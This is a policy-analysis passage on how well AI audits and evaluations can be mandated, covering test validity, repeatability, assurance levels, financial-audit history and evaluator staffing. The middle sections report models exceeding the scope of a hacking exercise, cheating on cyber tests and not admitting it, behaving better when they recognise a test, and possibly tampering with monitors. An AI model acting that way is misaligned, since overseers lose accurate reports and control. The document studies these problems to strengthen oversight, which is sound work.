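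The usual reply is to fix the goal in law and leave the methods open. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers to judge whether a framework would reduce catastrophic risk, while keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom likes combining one public standard with competing ways of testing against it.

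Local Law 144 also left some methods open, and the results show how this can go wrong. When real data are too scarce, auditors may use test data, and the department deliberately set no requirements for it "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function and another that used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Best practices had either not developed or not reached those auditors, and nobody was responsible for rejecting their methods.

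Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a verifier's licence must submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods, along with a plan for keeping them up to date, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate before granting the licence. If technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence. Methods can therefore change with the Under Secretary's approval, without a new statute. This makes the system depend heavily on one office's ability to tell a good plan from one that only sounds good.

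Flexibility about test methods is also easy to confuse with vagueness about the goal. The standard "benefits outweigh catastrophic risk" leaves the choice of tests open, as its supporters want, but it also fails to specify how much danger is tolerable, which better testing cannot determine. A legislature could specify more of the goal without naming benchmarks. It could set a maximum probability of catastrophe, say whose benefits count, or require verifiers to assume the worse case where evidence is limited. These are political choices, and they do not go out of date when a new model appears. If the legislature does not make them, each verifier will make them privately, and a developer that can choose its verifier will have some influence over them.

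## Checking that evaluation methods are good enough

A legislature that has decided how much risk is acceptable may still have no test that shows whether a developer meets the standard. Before a law attaches consequences to a test, the test should measure what its designers intend, give similar results when it is repeated or when different evaluators run it, and have some bearing on how the system behaves in real use. Evaluators can check all of these properties but have not yet done so for most AI tests.

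### Four properties and how to test them

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A biology exam, for example, may show that a model knows a lot about viruses without showing whether it could help a novice grow one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Content validity means that the test covers the whole quality, not only the parts that are easy to measure. Criterion validity means that scores track an outside measure of the same quality, such as how far novices get in a laboratory with the model's help. Scores should also agree with scores on tests of similar qualities (convergent evidence) and differ from scores on tests of unrelated qualities (discriminant evidence).

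In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the last idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, ranked the models on every benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. For *n* models whose ranks on two benchmarks differ by *d*, with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. If the second ranking were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the correlation would be −0.3, and the two benchmarks could hardly be measuring the same thing.

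Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. One score from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than the other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, weak agreement may only mean that two benchmarks define a concept in different but reasonable ways. Even then, if a mandate requires a good score for "safety" without naming the test, a developer can choose the test on which its model does well.

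Outsiders can make these comparisons more thoroughly if they have the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without such data nobody can tell what drives a benchmark score.

Repeatability is a separate problem, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If 9/43 is the true rate and the runs are independent, an evaluator who ran the exercise once would have a 79%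 chance of missing the problem. Ten runs would reduce that chance to about 10%, and getting it below 5% would take 13.

If an evaluator sees no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, that is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. A mandate should therefore specify how many runs it requires and how the auditor must report uncertainty. Researchers often don't report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

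Two auditors judging the same evidence can often agree by chance, so their percentage of agreement can mislead a regulator. Suppose each passes 90 of 100 systems. Even if they chose which systems to pass at random, they would agree on an average of 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on 82 systems gives a kappa of 0, and agreement on 94 gives about 0.67. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to publish figures for agreement between auditors, and want auditors to register their questions and measures of success before seeing any results.

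Automated graders need the same check. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search transcripts for signs that other models had sabotaged safety research. When people reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts, every one was a false alarm.

Ecological validity, which is how well test conditions match real ones, is probably the weakest of the four properties today. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents introduces more variation. Most tests cover only the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more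 than 57% of responsible-AI measures were aimed at the model and only 3% at the full system. Their own review covered 58 papers on auditing whole systems, nearly two-thirds of which proposed a method without applying an existing one.

An evaluator can first confirm that the version being tested has the same filters, tools and settings as the one people use. A stronger check is to write down predictions based on the test results, then compare them with records of use and incidents six months later.

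### From documents to dangerous capabilities

Evaluation tasks differ greatly in how many of these properties they have. Checks of documents and governance are the most mature, followed by security tests, capability tests and tests of behaviour. Judgements of total risk are much less mature than any of these.

To check governance, an auditor reads a company's safety policy and its records of release decisions, interviews the people who made those decisions, and looks for discrepancies. Two auditors who read the same dated record should rarely disagree about it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed interview questions for everyone from executives to affected members of the public, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the report. They tried these on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a tool for allocating housing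 assistance in a public agency, then interviewed six experts. The method was usable in both places and revealed problems specific to each. However, two trials by a method's own designers are weak evidence, and neither system was a frontier model. Kim and colleagues also did not try to show that a better process makes a system safer.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, so auditors may have few records to examine. A mandate can fix this fairly easily by requiring the records before it requires the audit.

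Companies outside AI have for decades hired penetration testers, who try to break into a client's systems with permission, and Brundage and colleagues consider this market better established than the rest of AI evaluation. A successful break-in is also usually easy to interpret, because a tester who obtains a secret file has shown that the file wasn't secure. A failed attempt proves less, since a better-funded attacker might have succeeded, or the tester may have targeted the wrong system. A company can protect its public product well but leave its unreleased models exposed, and at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

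Capability tests have the same asymmetry. Completing a simulated cyberattack is direct evidence that a model can do so, but a failure may be due to the evaluator's budget. In May 2026 AISI reported results from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, although it had used up to 100 million in experiments. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) explains that the limit helps in comparing models but understates what they can do. A newer version of one model also completed a simulated network that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts, so a capability result can become outdated even if the product's name stays the same. Lack of time can also cause tests to understate capabilities. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, had four business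 days with one OpenAI model. According to a standard that evaluators have adopted voluntarily, at least 20 are often necessary.

Scores can also be too high. AISI ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each and looked for cheating, which it defines as breaking a rule or taking a shortcut that the task did not permit. All five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, which AISI regards as lower bounds. Asking the models about their conduct helped little, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore have to inspect how a model reached its answer before they count it.

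An auditor who has done this can report with some confidence that a model did something dangerous. Any conclusion that it *cannot* depends on the budget, tools and time available, so a mandate should require the auditor to state them.

### Tests of behaviour, and models that recognise them

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while behavioural tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it hides mistakes or exceeds its instructions. The particular difficulty with behavioural tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

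Souly and colleagues measured models' awareness of being tested in two ways. They counted how often models mentioned being tested in their answers or prior reasoning, and they asked models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. An early version of one model mentioned the possibility in 13% to 17% of cases and an older model in 27% to 36%, with the higher figures when the models reasoned first. After AISI made its simulated workplace more realistic, models could barely distinguish ordinary coding tasks in it from real ones, but they could still recognise scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. A better simulation cannot entirely solve this, because real users seldom give a model such a chance, which makes the task itself suspicious.

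Later AISI work by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that newer Anthropic models took fewer forbidden actions than an older one, but also recognised much more often that the evaluation was testing their alignment, meaning whether they keep to their developers' intentions. The improvement may therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both, and the researchers could not confidently say which.

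Passing a test can be weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and that an unsafe model would misbehave in half of the situations it believes are real. The evaluator runs ten independent scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. If an unsafe model never recognises a test, it would pass all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so the chance that this model is unsafe falls from 20% to about 0.02%. If an unsafe model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it would pass each scenario with probability 0.95 and all ten with probability 0.6, so the chance falls only to 13%. If it recognises every test and behaves well, the chance stays at 20%. The inputs are invented, but they show that test awareness can remove most of the value of a clean result even when the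 scores are the same.

A model's belief that it is being tested weakens a bad result less than a good one. A model may misbehave only because it believes the people and systems in the test are fictional, and the test then exaggerates the danger. AISI left one model out of some results for a related reason. But models have sometimes mistaken real situations for simulations, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

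Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. This admission would be more useful if it included the size of the effect. For one recent model, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, judging by the model's internal workings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

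Evaluators can estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test by varying the cues that suggest one while keeping the task the same. The non-profit laboratory Transluce similarly varied who appeared to be using a model. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the average effects were small, but that models were more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about thirty AI companies, concludes that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not suspect observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, and a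 behaviour audit needs evidence from both real conversations and constructed tests.

Some behavioural findings are already useful. Mallen told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals. But that conclusion is based on many studies and incidents, and a mandated audit of one model in one month will have far less evidence.

### Judging total risk

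To judge total risk, an auditor must combine everything above with an estimate of what nobody has observed. Developers increasingly do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this form and argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that, if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

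An auditor can examine each claim but will struggle to estimate the risk they imply together, because the same words can reasonably mean different probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the remaining risk from this source is 0.01 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.3%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%, more than seven times as high.

The claims also concern the future. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators judge whether a company's current alignment techniques will still work on its models in three, six and twelve months. According to the paper, this would probably require large experiments and people as expert as senior alignment researchers. The academic foundations are thin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the main research on safety cases for alignment and notes that none of the cited work had been formally peer reviewed.

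Informed people therefore disagree even when they have read the same documents. For example, Anthropic decided that a new model had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research, but thezvi called this decision indefensible in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was making research at the company about 1.9 times as fast, although its figure was for a different internal model. thezvi agreed with Anthropic on biological risk, but complained that nobody could tell which result would have triggered the threshold. An auditor would also have difficulty telling which result should trigger it.

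### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At higher levels the auditor sees more, takes longer and relies less on what the company says about itself.

| Level | Work involved | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
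| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks on one system, mostly through the interface that customers use | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; documents that differ from practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
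| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and extensive monitoring | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

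In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they were very uncertain about both estimates.

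The upper levels were out of reach partly because an auditor cannot easily prove that nothing is missing from the records. One employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the records might look the same afterwards. Auditors could narrow the possibilities by accounting for all of a company's computing power, since a secret training run has to use some of it, but the techniques are immature. A conclusion at these levels also has to stay true after the auditor reaches it, which requires monitors that detect important changes almost at once.

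Secrecy makes this harder, because the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, offer a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computing power for practical use at scale. Researchers have also tested ways for a company and an evaluator to keep their secrets from each other during an evaluation, but only on small models that no customer uses.

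The levels mainly describe how far an auditor must trust the company, and much less how far anyone should trust the test. An auditor with complete access could confirm that a developer ran a benchmark honestly on the right model and still be wrong about the danger if the benchmark measures something else. Brundage and colleagues also ask auditors to check validity, and list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the doubts that remain at AAL-3. A law that requires "an AAL-2 audit" should therefore also specify what question the auditor must answer and what kind of method to use.

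### Can audits begin before the criteria are agreed?

Waiting for every method to mature might take many years. Respondents to NTIA's consultation disagreed about whether to start sooner. Some supporters of early action were tired of decades of self-regulation in technology. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body, argued that companies that certify themselves usually show only that they followed guidelines written by their own industry. Other respondents warned that audits, mandatory or voluntary, can become checklists that protect companies.

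NTIA wrote that auditors should at least be able to confirm a developer's claims about how a system performs, what its limits are and how the company governs it. For wider assurances that a system is trustworthy, it wanted replicable, standardised and transparent methods.

American financial auditing offers a test of this dispute because the law requiring audits came before binding auditing standards. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which required certified annual accounts from listed companies. The profession then had customs and some published guidance, but no binding set of auditing standards.

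In December 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, had invented about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on its books. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had forged the paperwork for stock in Canadian warehouses and for debts owed by customers. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse had approved the accounts for years. Its staff had checked the documents but had not visited the warehouses or written to the customers, which custom did not require.

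Within a year, in 1939, the profession began to expect auditors to observe the counting of stock and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. The SEC concluded in its 1940 report on the case that the auditors had broadly followed customary procedures but had not been vigilant enough. From 1941 the SEC required auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, which the profession formally adopted in 1948.

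This history partly supports the case for starting early. Congress imposed the mandate before standards were agreed, and the regime survived a serious failure and improved because of it. The legal duty probably helped, since it gave the SEC a reason to investigate the auditors as well as the swindler. The history also supports the sceptics, because for years investors had trusted certificates that were less reliable than they seemed. One case cannot show whether the standards would have come sooner or later without the mandate.

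AI differs from accounting in ways that mostly favour the sceptics. Accountants in 1933 had centuries of double-entry bookkeeping behind them, and New York had licensed public accountants since 1896. When the fraud came to light, auditors already knew how to count boxes in a warehouse, so the profession only had to make it compulsory. AI auditors are in a similar position when they check documents and governance, but nobody yet has a procedure for assessing behaviour or total risk that is as dependable as counting boxes and that a regulator could impose after a scandal. European officials have found that even written standards can arrive late.

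A model may also behave differently under test, whereas a stock of medicines does not change when an auditor arrives. The losses at McKesson & Robbins were financial. Improving a regime by learning from its failures is tolerable when investors can absorb the losses, but much less so when a failure could kill many people. That danger is a reason to start examining the most capable systems early and to avoid telling the public that they are safe because they passed.

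The most useful part of the 1939 reform for AI may be that auditors began to seek evidence from people the company did not control. An AI auditor could ask a cloud provider how much computing power a developer had bought and compare the answer with the developer's records, much as an accountant writes to a customer to confirm a debt.

### Matching the conclusion to the method

A workable rule is for a mandate to require only conclusions that the method's weakest property can support. If a test repeats perfectly and evaluators always agree on the score, but nobody has shown that the score relates to real use, the auditor should report only the score. Failures are usually better evidence than passes, so a regulator can act on a demonstrated failure before it can accept a pass as proof of safety.

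| Task | Conclusion a mandate can require now | Conclusion to hold back | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and governance | The company did or did not follow its written procedures in the cases examined | The procedures make its systems safe | Fewer incidents at companies with better procedures |
| Security | Testers did or did not break in, with stated time and resources | No capable attacker could break in | Repeated failure by independent, well-funded teams |
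| Capabilities | The model did or did not complete stated tasks, with a stated budget | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Results that stop rising as budget and skill increase |
| Behaviour | The model did or did not misbehave in stated scenarios, with an estimate of awareness | The model will behave well in use | Test results that predict behaviour in real use |
| Total risk | A reasoned opinion, with its assumptions and main doubts | Risk is below a legal limit | Independent teams that reach similar estimates from the same evidence |

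By this rule, the Illinois audit is mostly feasible, because it concerns whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework require. The adequacy assessment in the federal FRONTIER Act belongs in the last row. Verifiers could give the reasoned opinion now, and the Under Secretary could use it to decide where to look further, but it would be premature to treat a favourable opinion as proof that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

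A regulator should review these limits at least once a year and be prepared to lower them. If next year's models recognise a behaviour test that this year's models did not, the same test will support a weaker conclusion.

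## Estimating the evaluators and money needed

However good its methods are, a mandate can produce only as much evaluation as the available people can do. A regulator can estimate how many people that takes with one formula:

staff needed = (developers × evaluations a year × person-days each) ÷ productive days per evaluator

A person-day is one day's work by one person. Productive days are the days in a year that an evaluator spends on the mandated work, excluding holidays, training, administration and the design of new tests.

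In an invented example, a law covers 10 developers and requires 2 evaluations a year of each, and every evaluation takes 600 person-days. That is 12,000 person-days a year, or the work of 100 evaluators if each has 120 productive days a year. If conflicts of interest bar a third of all evaluators, the market has to contain 150, because 100 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 150. That figure is probably a little high, because it assumes that a barred evaluator can do no mandated work, and someone who owns shares in one developer could still evaluate another.

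The formula also assumes that work arrives evenly through the year, but a law might set a single filing date, or several developers might release models in the same season. If half of the 12,000 person-days fall in one quarter, and each evaluator has 30 productive days in that quarter, the work needs 200 evaluators.

Evaluators also aren't interchangeable. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, and that a role without one can't be audited. Suppose each evaluation needs 60 days from a specialist in biological weapons, and each specialist has 120 days available. Twenty evaluations then need 10 specialists. If the market has only 6, at most 12 evaluations can be completed, however many programmers apply. A regulator should therefore run the calculation for each scarce skill as well as for the total number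 of evaluators.

### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling the number of developers, the frequency of evaluation or the person-days doubles the result. The inputs differ mainly in how uncertain they are. The legislature chooses the frequency, and its definition of a developer roughly determines how many there are. The person-days are less certain because they depend on what evaluators have to do, and estimates of that vary enormously.

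The best published estimates come from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who should audit advanced AI. The study asked people who knew such audits how many full-time staff each task would take for one model, and for how long. Eleven replied: three from AI companies, three from regulators, two from universities and three from non-profits. The figures below are the respondents' estimates, made in early 2024, for one to three years ahead if the risks proved high. That period includes the present. The table converts the estimates using five working days a week and twenty a month.

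| Work on one model | Low estimate (person-days) | High estimate (person-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: procedures and risk management | 25 | 190 |
| Training data | 55 | 190 |
| Security | 70 | 180 |
| Model documentation and benchmarks | 35 | 80 |
| Four intensive kinds of test | 800 | 8,000 |
| Judging and managing the model tests | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 1,085 | 9,140 |

In the intensive tests, experts attack the model, engineers try to draw out its dangerous abilities, and researchers study how people use it and how it affects society. Respondents estimated that each test would take 10 to 100 people for a month, so they evidently knew little beyond the order of magnitude. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, which would be 240 person-days if they worked for a month, near the bottom of the range. The low and high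 totals are also too far apart, because an evaluation is unlikely to match every low estimate or every high one.

The next table varies one input of the invented example at a time. The ranges are assumptions, except the one for person-days, which runs from the lowest estimate for governance alone to the highest estimate for everything.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Evaluators needed |
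|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 5 to 20 | 50 to 200 |
| Evaluations a year | 2 | 1 to 4 | 50 to 200 |
| Person-days each | 600 | 25 to 9,140 | 4 to 1,523 |
| Productive days | 120 | 180 to 80 | 67 to 150 |
| Share of evaluators barred | None | None to two-thirds | 100 to 300 |

The number of evaluators needed depends on what legislators require auditors to assess. Auditing governance alone at the ten developers would take between 4 and 32 evaluators, while a full examination would take about 180 even on the low estimates. A small profession could therefore handle compliance audits like the one in Illinois, but the adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act could require hundreds of people if verifiers did the intensive tests themselves.

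A regulator can narrow the range cheaply by paying for two or three trial evaluations and recording everybody's hours.

### How many staff a government needs

Stein and colleagues also estimated the staff that a public body would need by comparing government staffing in nine existing auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

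For each regime, Stein and colleagues found the government unit responsible and looked for workforce plans or budget documents that showed how many people worked on audits. Where the documents did not divide the staff by task, they usually divided them equally. For aviation, they started with 5,140 employees in one office of the Federal Aviation Administration and attributed a third of them to certification, inspection and enforcement. They subtracted a fifth of that third for enforcement and added 452 people from another office, for a total of 1,822. The American aviation industry earned about $63 billion a year, so there were about 29 auditing staff per billion dollars. Multiplying by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, gives about 720, which they published as a range of 600 to 900.

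| US regime | Government staff on audits | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Electricity grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Governments employ the most auditing staff where officials examine the product themselves. Officials tend to do this where accidents could hurt many outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, and the information is sensitive. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI may meet these conditions. They recommend that public bodies run the most sensitive model tests and that private firms handle governance and security audits under public supervision. They therefore expect a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU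 to need hundreds of public staff.

They acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works or show that more staff would make one work better. They call the staffing figures initial and rough, and they note that an industry's revenue may not track its need for audits. For example, if the AI industry earned $250 billion, the aviation ratio would imply about 7,200 officials, although there would be nowhere near ten times as many frontier developers to examine.

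Some of the individual numbers are also less reliable than they appear in the table. The nuclear figure is based on 36 staff and a market of only $0.36 billion, as listed in the appendix. That is 100 staff per billion dollars, but the study uses 67. With the higher ratio, the scaled figure would be 2,500. The figure for company accounts includes only two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who handle the appointments and budget of a separate board that inspects auditors. The board itself employed several hundred people, so this row does not show that a government could supervise private AI auditors with a couple of dozen officials.

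"Hundreds" is still a reasonable planning figure for a regime in which the government tests models itself. The experts' estimates of person-days are consistent with that figure, but both ranges are so wide that their agreement is weak evidence.

### The evaluators and money available now

Few organisations do this work, and most are small. In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier auditing, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The full target is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

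Public institutes are larger but have other duties. The British government gave AISI's forerunner £100 million in 2023, and AISI later reported more than 100 technical staff. If half of them worked only on mandated evaluations, they could complete ten a year at 600 person-days each. Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million for 2024. The European Commission planned about 140 staff for its AI Office, many of them for work other than testing.

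An evaluation of 600 person-days takes five staff-years and costs about $2.3 million at AVERI's cost per person. Twenty such evaluations would cost about $46 million. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so two evaluations would add about 0.14% to its yearly AI costs. At the experts' highest estimate, they would add about 2%. The largest developers can afford this, however the law routes the money to evaluators.

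Public money is harder to find, but legislators have considered providing it. *The Auditor*, a blog post from thesythesis.ai, describes a bill called the Great American AI Act that would spend $100 million a year on having licensed auditors examine frontier developers twice a year. At AVERI's rates, that would pay for about 215 people. The post also identifies a problem that money may not solve: anyone who can check a frontier developer's work can also do that work, so every qualified examiner either comes from a developer or could get a job at one. Stein and colleagues put the typical American salary of a deep-learning engineer in 2024 at $150,000 to $182,000, compared with $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant.

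Official counts of the industry can make the supply of evaluators look much larger. DSIT says more than 524 companies operate in Britain's AI assurance market. It says they added about £1.01 billion in value in 2024, and that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. An earlier government survey counted about 12,500 employees in these companies. If each worked 120 productive days a year, together they could do 125 times the yearly work in the invented example.

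Hardly any of these companies could do the required task even once. "Assurance" covers everything from advice on data protection to software that monitors a bank's lending model, and many of the companies sell it alongside other services. The earlier survey classed only 84 of the 524 as specialists, and DSIT describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. Many of these firms have no reason to know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and a frontier developer may be unwilling to give them access to unreleased systems. A more useful count would include only people who have done the required task on a comparable system in the past year, and would record which developers each can work for.

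### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is the clearest case of a mandate that required more evaluation than the available evaluators could do. Makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017, after a scandal over breast implants filled with industrial silicone. It demanded better clinical evidence than the previous rules and required every notified body to apply for approval again.

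The new rules therefore increased the work for each certificate and cut the number of organisations allowed to do it. More than fifty bodies had worked under the old rules, but national authorities had approved about twenty under the new ones when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

The European Commission gave the figures in a January 2023 proposal to change the law. Manufacturers held 22,793 certificates under the old rules that would expire by May 2024, 17,095 of them in the last five months. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. Even if each new certificate replaced an old one, more than two-thirds of the old ones would have expired without a replacement, and hospitals could have lost devices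 that nobody had found to be unsafe.

In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 to qualify for the extension. The number of approved bodies grew from 36, as reported in the Commission's January 2023 proposal, to about 50 by 2025.

The Commission also blamed manufacturers, many of whom were not ready for assessment. Some had waited, and the extension helped them more than it helped companies that had paid for early certificates, which gives the next industry less reason to prepare early.

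A regulator could have predicted most of this in 2017, because it knew how many certificates existed, when they expired, and that organisations needed an authority's approval before they could issue new ones. An AI regulator that licenses evaluators should include the time licensing takes when it estimates how long building capacity will take.

### Cybersecurity certification for US defence contractors

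The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to make American defence contractors prove that they protect sensitive government information. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) traces its history. The Defense Department introduced it in 2020 with third-party assessments as a central feature, reviewed it in 2021, cut its five levels to three, and let many contractors assess themselves. Writing the regulations took until 2025. The first phase, which relied on self-assessment, started on 10 November that year. Certification by outside assessors was due to become compulsory at Level 2, the middle level, on 10 November 2026.

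About 80,000 contractors needed a CMMC Level 2 certificate, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. ISI's *CMMC timeline planning in 2026* (2026) puts the number at about 118,000, citing a February 2026 meeting of the body that accredits the assessors. At that point there were around 100 authorised assessment firms and fewer than 800 certified assessors. Assuming an assessment takes 20 person-days and each assessor has 120 productive days a year, 800 assessors could complete 4,800 assessments a year and would need almost 17 years to assess 80,000 contractors.

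In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, reported that the department had not documented what it would do if private assessors could not meet the demand. Officials replied that they could issue waivers. GAO answered that waivers would not fix the cause of a shortage and, if frequent, could undermine the purpose of checking contractors. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such outside risks.

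Quality was a concern too. In 2025, the department's inspector general found that officials had not properly checked whether assessment firms were eligible before authorising them, according to the law firm Wiley's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting*. The inspector general's recommendations included verifying within 30 days that every firm's head of quality control was certified, and revoking the authorisation of firms whose head was not. A regulator that revokes authorisations will have fewer evaluators than it had counted.

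Yet most of the assessors were not busy. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that in one month they used 8% of their capacity of 1,496 assessments, and that use had averaged below 10% since the programme began. That capacity figure looks generous, because with fewer than 800 assessors each working ten productive days a month, it allows only about five person-days per assessment. If each assessment took 20 person-days, monthly capacity would be 400, and the assessors would still have used only about 30% of it.

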